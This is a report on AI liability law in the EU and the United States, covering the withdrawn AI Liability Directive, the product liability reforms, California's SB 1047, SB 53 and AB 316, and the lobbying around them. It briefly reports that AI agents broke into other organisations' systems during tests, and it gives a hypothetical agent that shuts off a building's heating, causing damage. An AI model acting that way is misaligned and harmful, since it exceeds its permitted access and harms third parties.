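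The Commission presented the proposal partly as good for business. Among European companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started, 43% cited liability as an obstacle in a 2020 survey, making it the most cited external obstacle. Several governments were considering their own AI liability laws, and a company selling across Europe might have had to deal with 27 different sets of rules. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the European AI market.

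Article 1 limited the directive to fault-based tort claims, so it would not have affected contracts or strict liability. Under Article 2, the harm had to come from an AI system's output, or from its failure to produce one when it should have. Companies could sue as well as individuals.

Article 3 dealt with evidence about AI systems, but only those that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Someone who suspected that such a system had harmed them could ask its developer or deployer for evidence. If the developer or deployer refused, a court could order disclosure, even before a lawsuit began, provided the person had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed the order, the court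 would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

Article 4 contained the central provision, a rebuttable presumption about causation. In a lawsuit over AI there are usually two causal links to prove. The defendant's fault has to have affected the system's output, and the output has to have caused the harm. Article 4 would have helped only with the first. As EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* sets out, the court would have presumed that link if three conditions held:

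1. The claimant had proved a breach of a duty of care directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, or the court had presumed a breach because the defendant withheld evidence.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The European Commission's notes on the text give examples. If a company used a system outside the area where it was supposed to operate, and the accident happened there, the breach probably influenced the output. If the company's only breach was failing to file a document with a regulator, that breach probably did not influence the output.

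The rest of Article 4 narrowed the presumption. A claimant suing the developer of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of listed AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. People who used AI privately were mostly exempt from it. Any defendant could defeat it by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

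Article 5 of the proposed directive put off the question of strict liability. Member states would have had two years to apply the directive, and the Commission another five to report on whether some AI operators should face strict liability and compulsory insurance. Parliament had asked for both in 2020, so it would have waited about a decade for an answer even on the fastest timetable.

### A rejected job applicant

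The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used recruitment software as an example. An invented case of that kind shows how much the proposal would have helped. A haulage company receives 400 applications for one job and buys an AI system that scores them and automatically rejects all but the top 20. One applicant, Marta, trained at a small vocational college, and the developer's training data included almost nobody from such colleges. The system gives her a low score and rejects her. She stays unemployed for six months and wants €12,000 in lost wages.

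EU equality law already eases the burden of proof for people who suspect discrimination on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. It does not help Marta, because the college she attended isn't a protected characteristic. She has to rely on ordinary tort law.

| What Marta needs | Ordinary fault rules | The 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's records | Depends on the country, and often unavailable before she sues | A court could order disclosure before she sued, if her claim was plausible |
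| Proof that the developer was at fault | She must prove it | She must prove a breach of the AI Act's rules on data, unless the developer disobeyed a disclosure order |
| Proof that the fault lowered her score | She must prove it | The court would presume it if it was reasonably likely |
| Proof that the score cost her wages | She must prove it | She must prove it |

The link in the third row is the most expensive to prove, because Marta might have to pay an expert €30,000 to retrain the system on better data and compare the scores. With the presumption, the developer would have to run that test, and would win if the corrected system still gave her a low score.

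She would still have trouble with the last row. If she had reached the final 20, her chance of getting the job might have been about one in 20. A court that compensates people for lost chances would award her 5% of €12,000, or €600, but other courts might award nothing. The directive did not harmonise the kinds of loss that national courts compensate, and some countries rarely allow tort claims for purely financial losses. The presumption would have made Marta's case cheaper to prove, but it would still hardly have been worth bringing alone.

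The directive might not have helped her if a recruiter had looked at her score and then rejected her, because the company could have argued that a person made the decision and the AI only advised. According to the proposal's introduction, the directive did not need to cover such cases. Belgium's government, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, objected that this invited companies to have employees rubber-stamp whatever the AI recommended.

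### Objections from the governments

Negotiations paused while the EU finished the AI Act, which became law in 2024. When they resumed, the Council asked governments for written comments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects answers from 14 governments, few of which were enthusiastic.

France wanted the talks to stop. Its government argued that French tort law had adapted to new technologies before, that French judges could already order disclosure and presume causation, and that the new product liability rules would cover many cases. It added that at a meeting on 17 May 2024, most member states had expressed major reservations about continuing. If that was right, at most 13 of the 27 states had no such reservations, fewer than the 15 normally needed to pass a directive.

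Finland strongly opposed letting people demand evidence before they sued. Sweden doubted that the directive was necessary. Italy could accept a presumption only if it did not amount to strict liability in practice. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems.

Other governments complained that the proposal did too little for victims. The Dutch government supported its aims but thought its conditions would make proof harder than it already was under Dutch law. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The AI may have failed to recognise the chair, or the AI may have recognised it but the steering failed. The parents would have to prove that the AI was to blame before they could use a presumption meant to help people who cannot see inside an AI system.

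Belgium asked why victims of low-risk systems should get less help, since their cases might be just as hard to prove. Latvia raised the possibility of strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act bans. Austria reported that the groups it had consulted disagreed about the proposal but all found it very complicated.

Hungary, then chairing the Council, tried to save Article 4 by shortening it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) proposed deleting the list of AI Act breaches, the distinction between high-risk and other systems, and the requirement that the fault had probably influenced the output. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused their damage. This version was easier to read and much more favourable to claimants, so it answered the Dutch objections better than the French ones. When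 officials met on 11 November, several states still questioned whether the directive added anything, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

### How the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, published on the evening of 11 February, that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Earlier that day JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He had also met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, there.

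Parliament's consumer protection committee initially kept working on the directive, although Kosma Złotowski of Poland, the member drafting its opinion, strongly opposed it, as Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* reports. By May 2025 the committee had sided with him. It called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee, which had the main responsibility, to propose rejecting it.

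The Commission confirmed its decision at the end of July and formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament never voted on the directive, though some guides to EU law say Parliament adopted it. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* shows that the legal affairs committee had planned to vote in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February.

Some members wanted Parliament to challenge the withdrawal in court, but the legal affairs committee refused by an overwhelming majority on 3 December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that centre-right opposition was decisive, and that progressive members gave way to avoid harming their case for another lawsuit.

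### Whether lobbying killed it

Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would benefit large technology companies, and blamed pressure from their lobbyists. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, welcomed the decision and said it reflected concerns among governments and members of Parliament as well as companies. In April 2025 consumer groups and other civil-society organisations asked the Commission to start work on new rules.

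Companies did ask for the proposal to be withdrawn. Before the withdrawal, a liberal member told colleagues that many of the stakeholders she had met wanted the Commission to drop it, because they knew of no case that existing law did not cover. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes her calling the proposal "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". But the request and the result match only broadly, because the Commission withdrew the whole text and left no unusual wording to trace back to a lobbyist. Commissioners publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, but the entries usually give only a broad subject such as AI policy, and a meeting doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

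Vance's speech is even weaker evidence. The Commission takes weeks or months to prepare its work programme, so a speech on the morning of publication almost certainly came too late to affect it, though American pressure in the preceding weeks could have. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, asked the Commission for its documents on the withdrawal, partly to settle rumours about the Vance meeting, and sued when it did not produce them. Kroet quotes him in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* as saying that the requests had been "an opportunity for the Commission to clear up such rumours".

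Opposition from governments better explains the directive's withdrawal. According to France, most member states had major reservations by May 2024, nine months before the withdrawal and before Donald Trump's re-election. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

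The governments' written comments read more like the work of civil lawyers defending national court procedure than of an industry defending its profits. The Netherlands complained that the presumption was too hard for victims to use, and Belgium asked for more protection against low-risk systems. No technology company would have lobbied for either. Lobbyists could still have worked through the governments, since France had argued for lighter rules on the most capable AI models in 2023, when its own start-up Mistral was lobbying against strict ones.

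Overlap with the new product liability rules gave governments another reason to drop the AI Liability Directive. Those rules already covered injuries and property damage, the harms most likely to interest voters. The directive would mostly have added claims for financial loss and discrimination, and no government could cite a well-known case of either. In the American campaigns, the strongest opponent of a liability shield was often an injured group with lawyers, but no comparable group in Europe was demanding the directive. Even the European consumer organisation BEUC had called it a disappointment in 2022, because consumers would still have to prove fault.

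The Commission was also cutting regulation more broadly. It announced the withdrawal of 37 proposals at once, including a patent regulation that Parliament had already approved. This explains why it abandoned the liability proposal after two and a half years, although it has often left stalled proposals pending for much longer.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led states to "apply the rules in different ways". Almost any directive has that effect, but without this one states apply 27 different sets of rules, which is why Voss had defended the proposal.

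On this evidence, lobbying probably helped to end the AI liability directive but was not decisive. The same companies were also unhappy with the stricter product liability directive, but the EU adopted it with little resistance from governments.

### The product liability rules that passed

Europe has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, when it adopted a directive in the long aftermath of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. An injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer had been careless. The directive was written for physical goods, and courts and scholars disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

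The Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022. Parliament approved it by 543 votes to 6 in March 2024, and it became Directive 2024/2853 that October. The directive defines software as a product, whether the software is part of a machine, a separate program or an online service. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's introduction treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

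A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers used to escape liability if a defect arose after a product left their control. They can no longer do so if the defect comes from a faulty update, or from the lack of a security update, while they still control the software.

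A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Unlike under the withdrawn directive, they have to sue first. The court then presumes that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

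A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

The Dutch government's example of an AI vacuum cleaner shows how much simpler this is for a victim. If the machine knocks over a chair and hurts a baby, the parents do not need to know whether the AI or the steering failed, because the manufacturer is responsible for both. Driving into furniture is also arguably an obvious malfunction.

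The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy, discrimination, or damage to property used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as payments for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. A European airline in Delta's position after the CrowdStrike outage would also get nothing under the directive for its cancelled flights.

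Liability for a chatbot's dangerous advice is less clear. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that wrong information does not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A developer could argue that its chatbot's advice is information, and an injured user could reply that the software itself was defective. The user seems to have the better argument, since the directive names AI systems as products, but no court has yet decided the question.

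The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a volunteer publishes an image-recognition program, and a company builds it into a medical scanner that misses a tumour because of a flaw in the program. The patient can sue the company but not the volunteer. The exception is harder to apply to a large company that gives away an AI model to attract customers to its paid services, because giving the model away may be a commercial activity.

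Technology trade groups such as DigitalEurope wanted stand-alone software left out and warned that the presumptions came close to reversing the burden of proof, but the directive covers such software and keeps the presumptions. Manufacturers also lost the rule that victims bore the first €500 of property damage, and the option for states to cap total liability for identical products at €70 million. The directive forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract, so the licence terms that protect software makers in the United States do not shield them from these claims.

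Industry kept one important defence. A manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. An AI developer might invoke it when a model behaves in a way that no known test would have predicted. If courts accept such arguments readily, developers will have less to gain from inventing better tests. But the defence depends on the best knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew, so a developer can't use it simply because it failed to look for the defect.

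### The deadline of 9 December 2026

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so for some years courts will have to determine when a product, or a substantially modified version of it, went on sale.

Member states had two years to change their laws, and not all have done so. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Austria's government consulted on a draft until 12 November 2026 but had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the two-year deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

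The delay matters to victims because a directive does not directly bind private companies. If faulty software injures someone in Austria before the new law is in force, the victim will have to sue under the old Austrian act. Judges must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows, and the victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but neither is as good as a clear right to sue the manufacturer.

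One of the presumptions will also have less effect on AI at first, because it depends on a breach of mandatory safety rules and the EU has postponed many of those in the AI Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The same delay would have weakened the AI Liability Directive, because its presumption against developers of high-risk systems depended on breaches of those rules.

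### What the withdrawal left uncovered

The two directives would have overlapped for injuries but covered different ground elsewhere.

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A defective AI product injures a person | Strict liability | Help with proving fault |
| An AI system wrongly rejects a job or loan application | Not covered | Help with proving fault |
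| A company loses money because of another firm's AI | Not covered | Help with proving fault |
| A deployer uses a sound AI system carelessly | Generally not covered | Help with proving fault |

Victims in the last three rows can still sue under national law, where claims based on fault now depend on each country's tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). EU data protection law also entitles people to compensation for unlawful use of their personal data, and equality law helps with some kinds of discrimination. But no EU rule makes it easier to prove that a careless deployer's AI caused a financial loss, or lets victims in every member state demand the records of a high-risk system before deciding whom to sue.

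A study for Parliament published in July 2025 concluded that the two directives together would not have been enough. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, the study recommended a separate strict liability law for high-risk AI systems, much as Parliament had in 2020.

The debate revived in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Product Liability Directive gives those organisations little help because they are businesses, their losses are mostly financial, and a model that its developer is still testing may not be on the market. The AI Liability Directive would have let them sue for any careless use of AI, and a court would have presumed causation if it found the link too difficult to prove. But the directive's disclosure rules applied only to high-risk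 systems, and France pointed out in 2024 that they left out the developers of general-purpose models.

In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as sales. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines under that act punish companies without compensating anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force.

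The Commission has sided with Kokalari so far. At a summit in Dublin that month, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). By early December the Commission had not proposed a replacement for the withdrawn directive.

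## AI liability in the United States, 2023 to 2025

American AI companies first asked legislators for regulation, then mostly opposed the rules legislators wrote. California came closest to a special liability law for advanced AI with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that its governor vetoed. The law that replaced it in 2025 requires developers to disclose more but adds little to their potential liability.

### The Senate hearings

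In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. In his written testimony, he called it "vital" that companies building the most powerful models meet safety requirements, including testing before release. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested a federal right for injured people to sue AI companies, Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. That September Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced models and a private right of action. Congress did not act on the proposal. Fortune (2024) reports that by July 2024 Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after that year's elections.

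In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six AI hearings the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Her text describes 10 of 16 participants as industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix classes eight of them simply as technology industry and lists another five as having a present or past connection with the industry.

Leach sorted the testimony into themes and found three framings that executives often used and senators often repeated:

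- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must stay ahead of China, and light regulation is the American way to do it.

Senators sometimes left out the executives' caveats. Altman said current systems could not yet cure cancer, while Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach is openly critical of the industry, and she chose and labelled the passages herself. Her study shows that senators and executives talked alike, but not that executives changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal thought a pause in AI development was unrealistic, but he compared the industry to a gold rush without enough law enforcers and wanted people to be able to sue.

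### How SB 1047 changed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its final version also required that they cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

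The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses SB 1047 as it stood in March. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the text that passed in August.

| | March 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Certify that the model has no hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
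| Penalty for lying | Perjury | No mention of perjury |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, an existing state agency and a new nine-member board |
| Fines | Up to 10% of development costs excluding labour, then 30% | Up to 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Could include deleting the model, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Injunctions, without that condition |
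| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |

The amendments also strengthened parts of the bill. They made annual audits compulsory and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a careless developer even if there was no harm or imminent threat. They moved that condition to fines, which the bill had previously allowed without it.

The fines were small compared with the harms. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the first fine could not exceed $10 million, which was 2% of the $500 million loss that counted as a critical harm. But the attorney general could also seek compensation and punitive damages, which had no such limit.

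Neither version let injured people sue a developer for violating the bill. They would have had to bring an ordinary tort claim, usually for negligence. The final text might have helped them by listing factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. These included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies.

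Two other clauses addressed ways companies avoid paying. One voided any contract that waived liability for violating the bill or shifted it to customers, so developers could not have relied on the kind of licence terms that protect other software makers. The other required courts to disregard a corporate structure if the companies had set it up to unreasonably avoid liability and the structure would prevent the state from collecting.

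### Who asked for the changes

The clearest evidence of influence concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if legislators made a list of changes. It wanted less enforcement before harm occurred, and more liability if a poor safety protocol led to a catastrophe. It argued that developers should have a duty to take reasonable measures against misuse by terrorists, because they can train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product.

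| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Accepted for most fines, but not for injunctions |
| Make the quality of the safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency adjust which models the bill covers | Accepted, but with a new board to approve the changes |
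| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | Accepted |
| Delete the rule that cloud companies check their customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Rejected |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower protections | Rejected |

Some of these matches are specific, particularly the named agency and the clause on safety protocols, and Anthropic made its request before the amendments. Wiener also said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had requested, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

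Other companies had asked for some of the same changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had objected to the perjury clause, the fines and the power to order a model's deletion. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter from Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Legislators might therefore have removed the perjury clause even without Anthropic's letter.

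Andreessen Horowitz also complained that the bill created new civil liability. It argued that contracts and the economic loss rule had previously limited what developers could owe. Supporters of the bill considered that protection part of the problem. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes one supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice, as saying that "liability is alien to tech".

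Meta, which lets anyone download and adapt its Llama models, wrote in June that the bill would require developers to "meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. GovTech reports that Meta also objected that developers could be responsible for how others used their technology, and called this obligation disproportionate. The final bill excluded harms to which a model had not materially contributed, but it still covered harms that a model had "materially enabled", so it did not remove Meta's main worry.

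Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned of confusing and inconsistent standards. Even after the August amendments, the technology trade group CCIA (2024) and its allies argued that the bill's effects would go "far beyond" the largest companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked Newsom to veto the bill.

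OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony, which the Senate committee had quoted in support of the bill. In a letter dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security. The letter did not ask for changes to any liability clause. OpenAI's support for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any.

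### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without mentioning liability in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

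These reasons only partly match the industry's. Newsom's preference for regulating uses of AI resembles what IBM's Christina Montgomery told the Senate in 2023. But he rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. His concern about smaller models also conflicts with the opponents' most common complaint, that the bill would hurt start-ups, because a law that covered smaller models would have hurt start-ups more.

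The opposition probably made it easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked him to, and Nancy Pelosi also criticised it. But he had warned against over-regulating AI in May, before Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI sent their letters, so he might have vetoed it even without the letters. The evidence that companies influenced the bill's text is much stronger than the evidence that they caused its veto.

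### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote a new bill that drew on them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

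SB 53 dropped the general duty of reasonable care, the mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement, and the clause against contractual waivers. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law's disclosure and reporting rules, and can collect no more than $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Employees can sue over retaliation, but people injured by a model can't sue under the law.

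The bill's wording changed considerably as it moved through the legislature. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee left the size of the fine open. A later analysis by the same committee lists amendments that stopped cities and counties from making their own rules and kept developers' assessments of models used only inside the company out of public view. At that point Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

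Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The law also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested in 2024. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* again asked for consistent federal guidelines. SB 53 partly meets this request by letting California accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its own incident reports.

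SB 53 could still help a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit. If a developer publishes a promise to test for a danger and then skips the test, the promise is useful evidence of what the developer considered reasonable. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic described safety protocols as a public record of companies' beliefs about the standard of care.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

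| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can sue a developer over safety violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

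*Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure costs developers much less than paying for accidents, which helps explain why some accepted it.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California changed tort law directly with AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. The law, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

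Suppose a property company lets an AI agent control a building's heating. The agent turns the heating off during a cold spell to save money, and a tenant's pipes burst. The company can't escape liability by saying the agent made the decision, but it can still argue that the pipes were already faulty or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The tenant still has to prove negligence or another ordinary claim.

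AB 316 mainly stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Courts might have rejected that argument anyway, since a program can't be sued or pay damages, but the law saves claimants the cost of fighting over it. The law applies to models of every size and does not make companies strictly liable.

### The attempt to block state laws

As states wrote more AI laws, companies increasingly asked Congress to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI.

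The House text mentioned state laws that imposed civil liability on AI systems, but made an exception for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably have survived, while SB 53 and AB 316 probably would not have.

The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors and many child-safety groups also objected. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn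 abandoned the agreement within about a day, after critics said the exemptions were too weak.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the defeat is good evidence that heavy lobbying was not enough. The opponents were much better organised than the future accident victims in Olson's theory, because they included officials who stood to lose their own powers.

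Supporters failed again in December, when congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and AB 316 remained in force. In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law to override state rules, an effort that continued in Congress in 2026.

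### Two liability bills in Congress

Senators also introduced two bills in 2025 that dealt with liability itself. In June Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would have given developers a safe harbor when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers used their AI systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer had to publish technical information about the model and its intended behaviour, and tell professionals about its known failures. The safe harbor did not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

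In September Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Hawley proposed nearly the opposite. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Developers could not use contracts to waive this liability, and states could adopt stronger rules.

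If a radiologist relied on an AI system that overlooked a tumour, under Lummis's bill the patient could sue the radiologist but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. The radiologist would then have the strongest legal reason to prevent the error, but the developer would be better able to fix its cause, because the radiologist can recheck the scan but can't retrain the model. Under the Durbin-Hawley bill, the patient could also sue the developer without first having to persuade a court that software is a product.

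Two weeks before Durbin and Hawley introduced their bill, Hawley chaired a hearing at which parents described how their children had harmed or killed themselves after using chatbots. Senators in the 2023 hearings had mostly discussed future dangers with executives and academics, whereas now families were asking for the right to sue. This fits the pattern in earlier industries, where injuries led people to organise against companies, but neither bill had received a vote by the end of 2025.

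### Lobbying and campaign money

The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying disclosures. The figures for individual companies come from the same kind of disclosure and cover all their federal lobbying, including on chip exports, copyright and energy. They exclude state lobbying, including what companies spent on SB 1047.

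| Spender | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024, about $3 million in 2025 | All federal lobbying |
| Anthropic | $280,000 in 2023, $720,000 in 2024, about $3.1 million in 2025 | All federal lobbying |
| Meta | About $26 million in 2025 | All federal lobbying, much of it on social media |
| Leading the Future | More than $100 million | Money that backers had committed when it launched in August 2025 |
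| Meta's California super PAC | $20 million in 2025 | Money Meta gave it for state elections |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted national rules for AI and promised to oppose politicians who supported what it considered excessive state regulation. In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Supporters of stricter rules announced a rival network the same month, with a goal of $50 million.

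These sums don't show that the spending changed any legislator's vote. Leading the Future could not have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047 or the Senate's rejection of the ban on state laws, because it did not exist yet. Its campaign against Bores began a month before Hochul signed the weaker RAISE Act, and technology companies had pressed her to change the bill. But she also had a practical reason to copy SB 53, since the largest developers already had to comply with it in California.

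## AI liability in the United States in 2026

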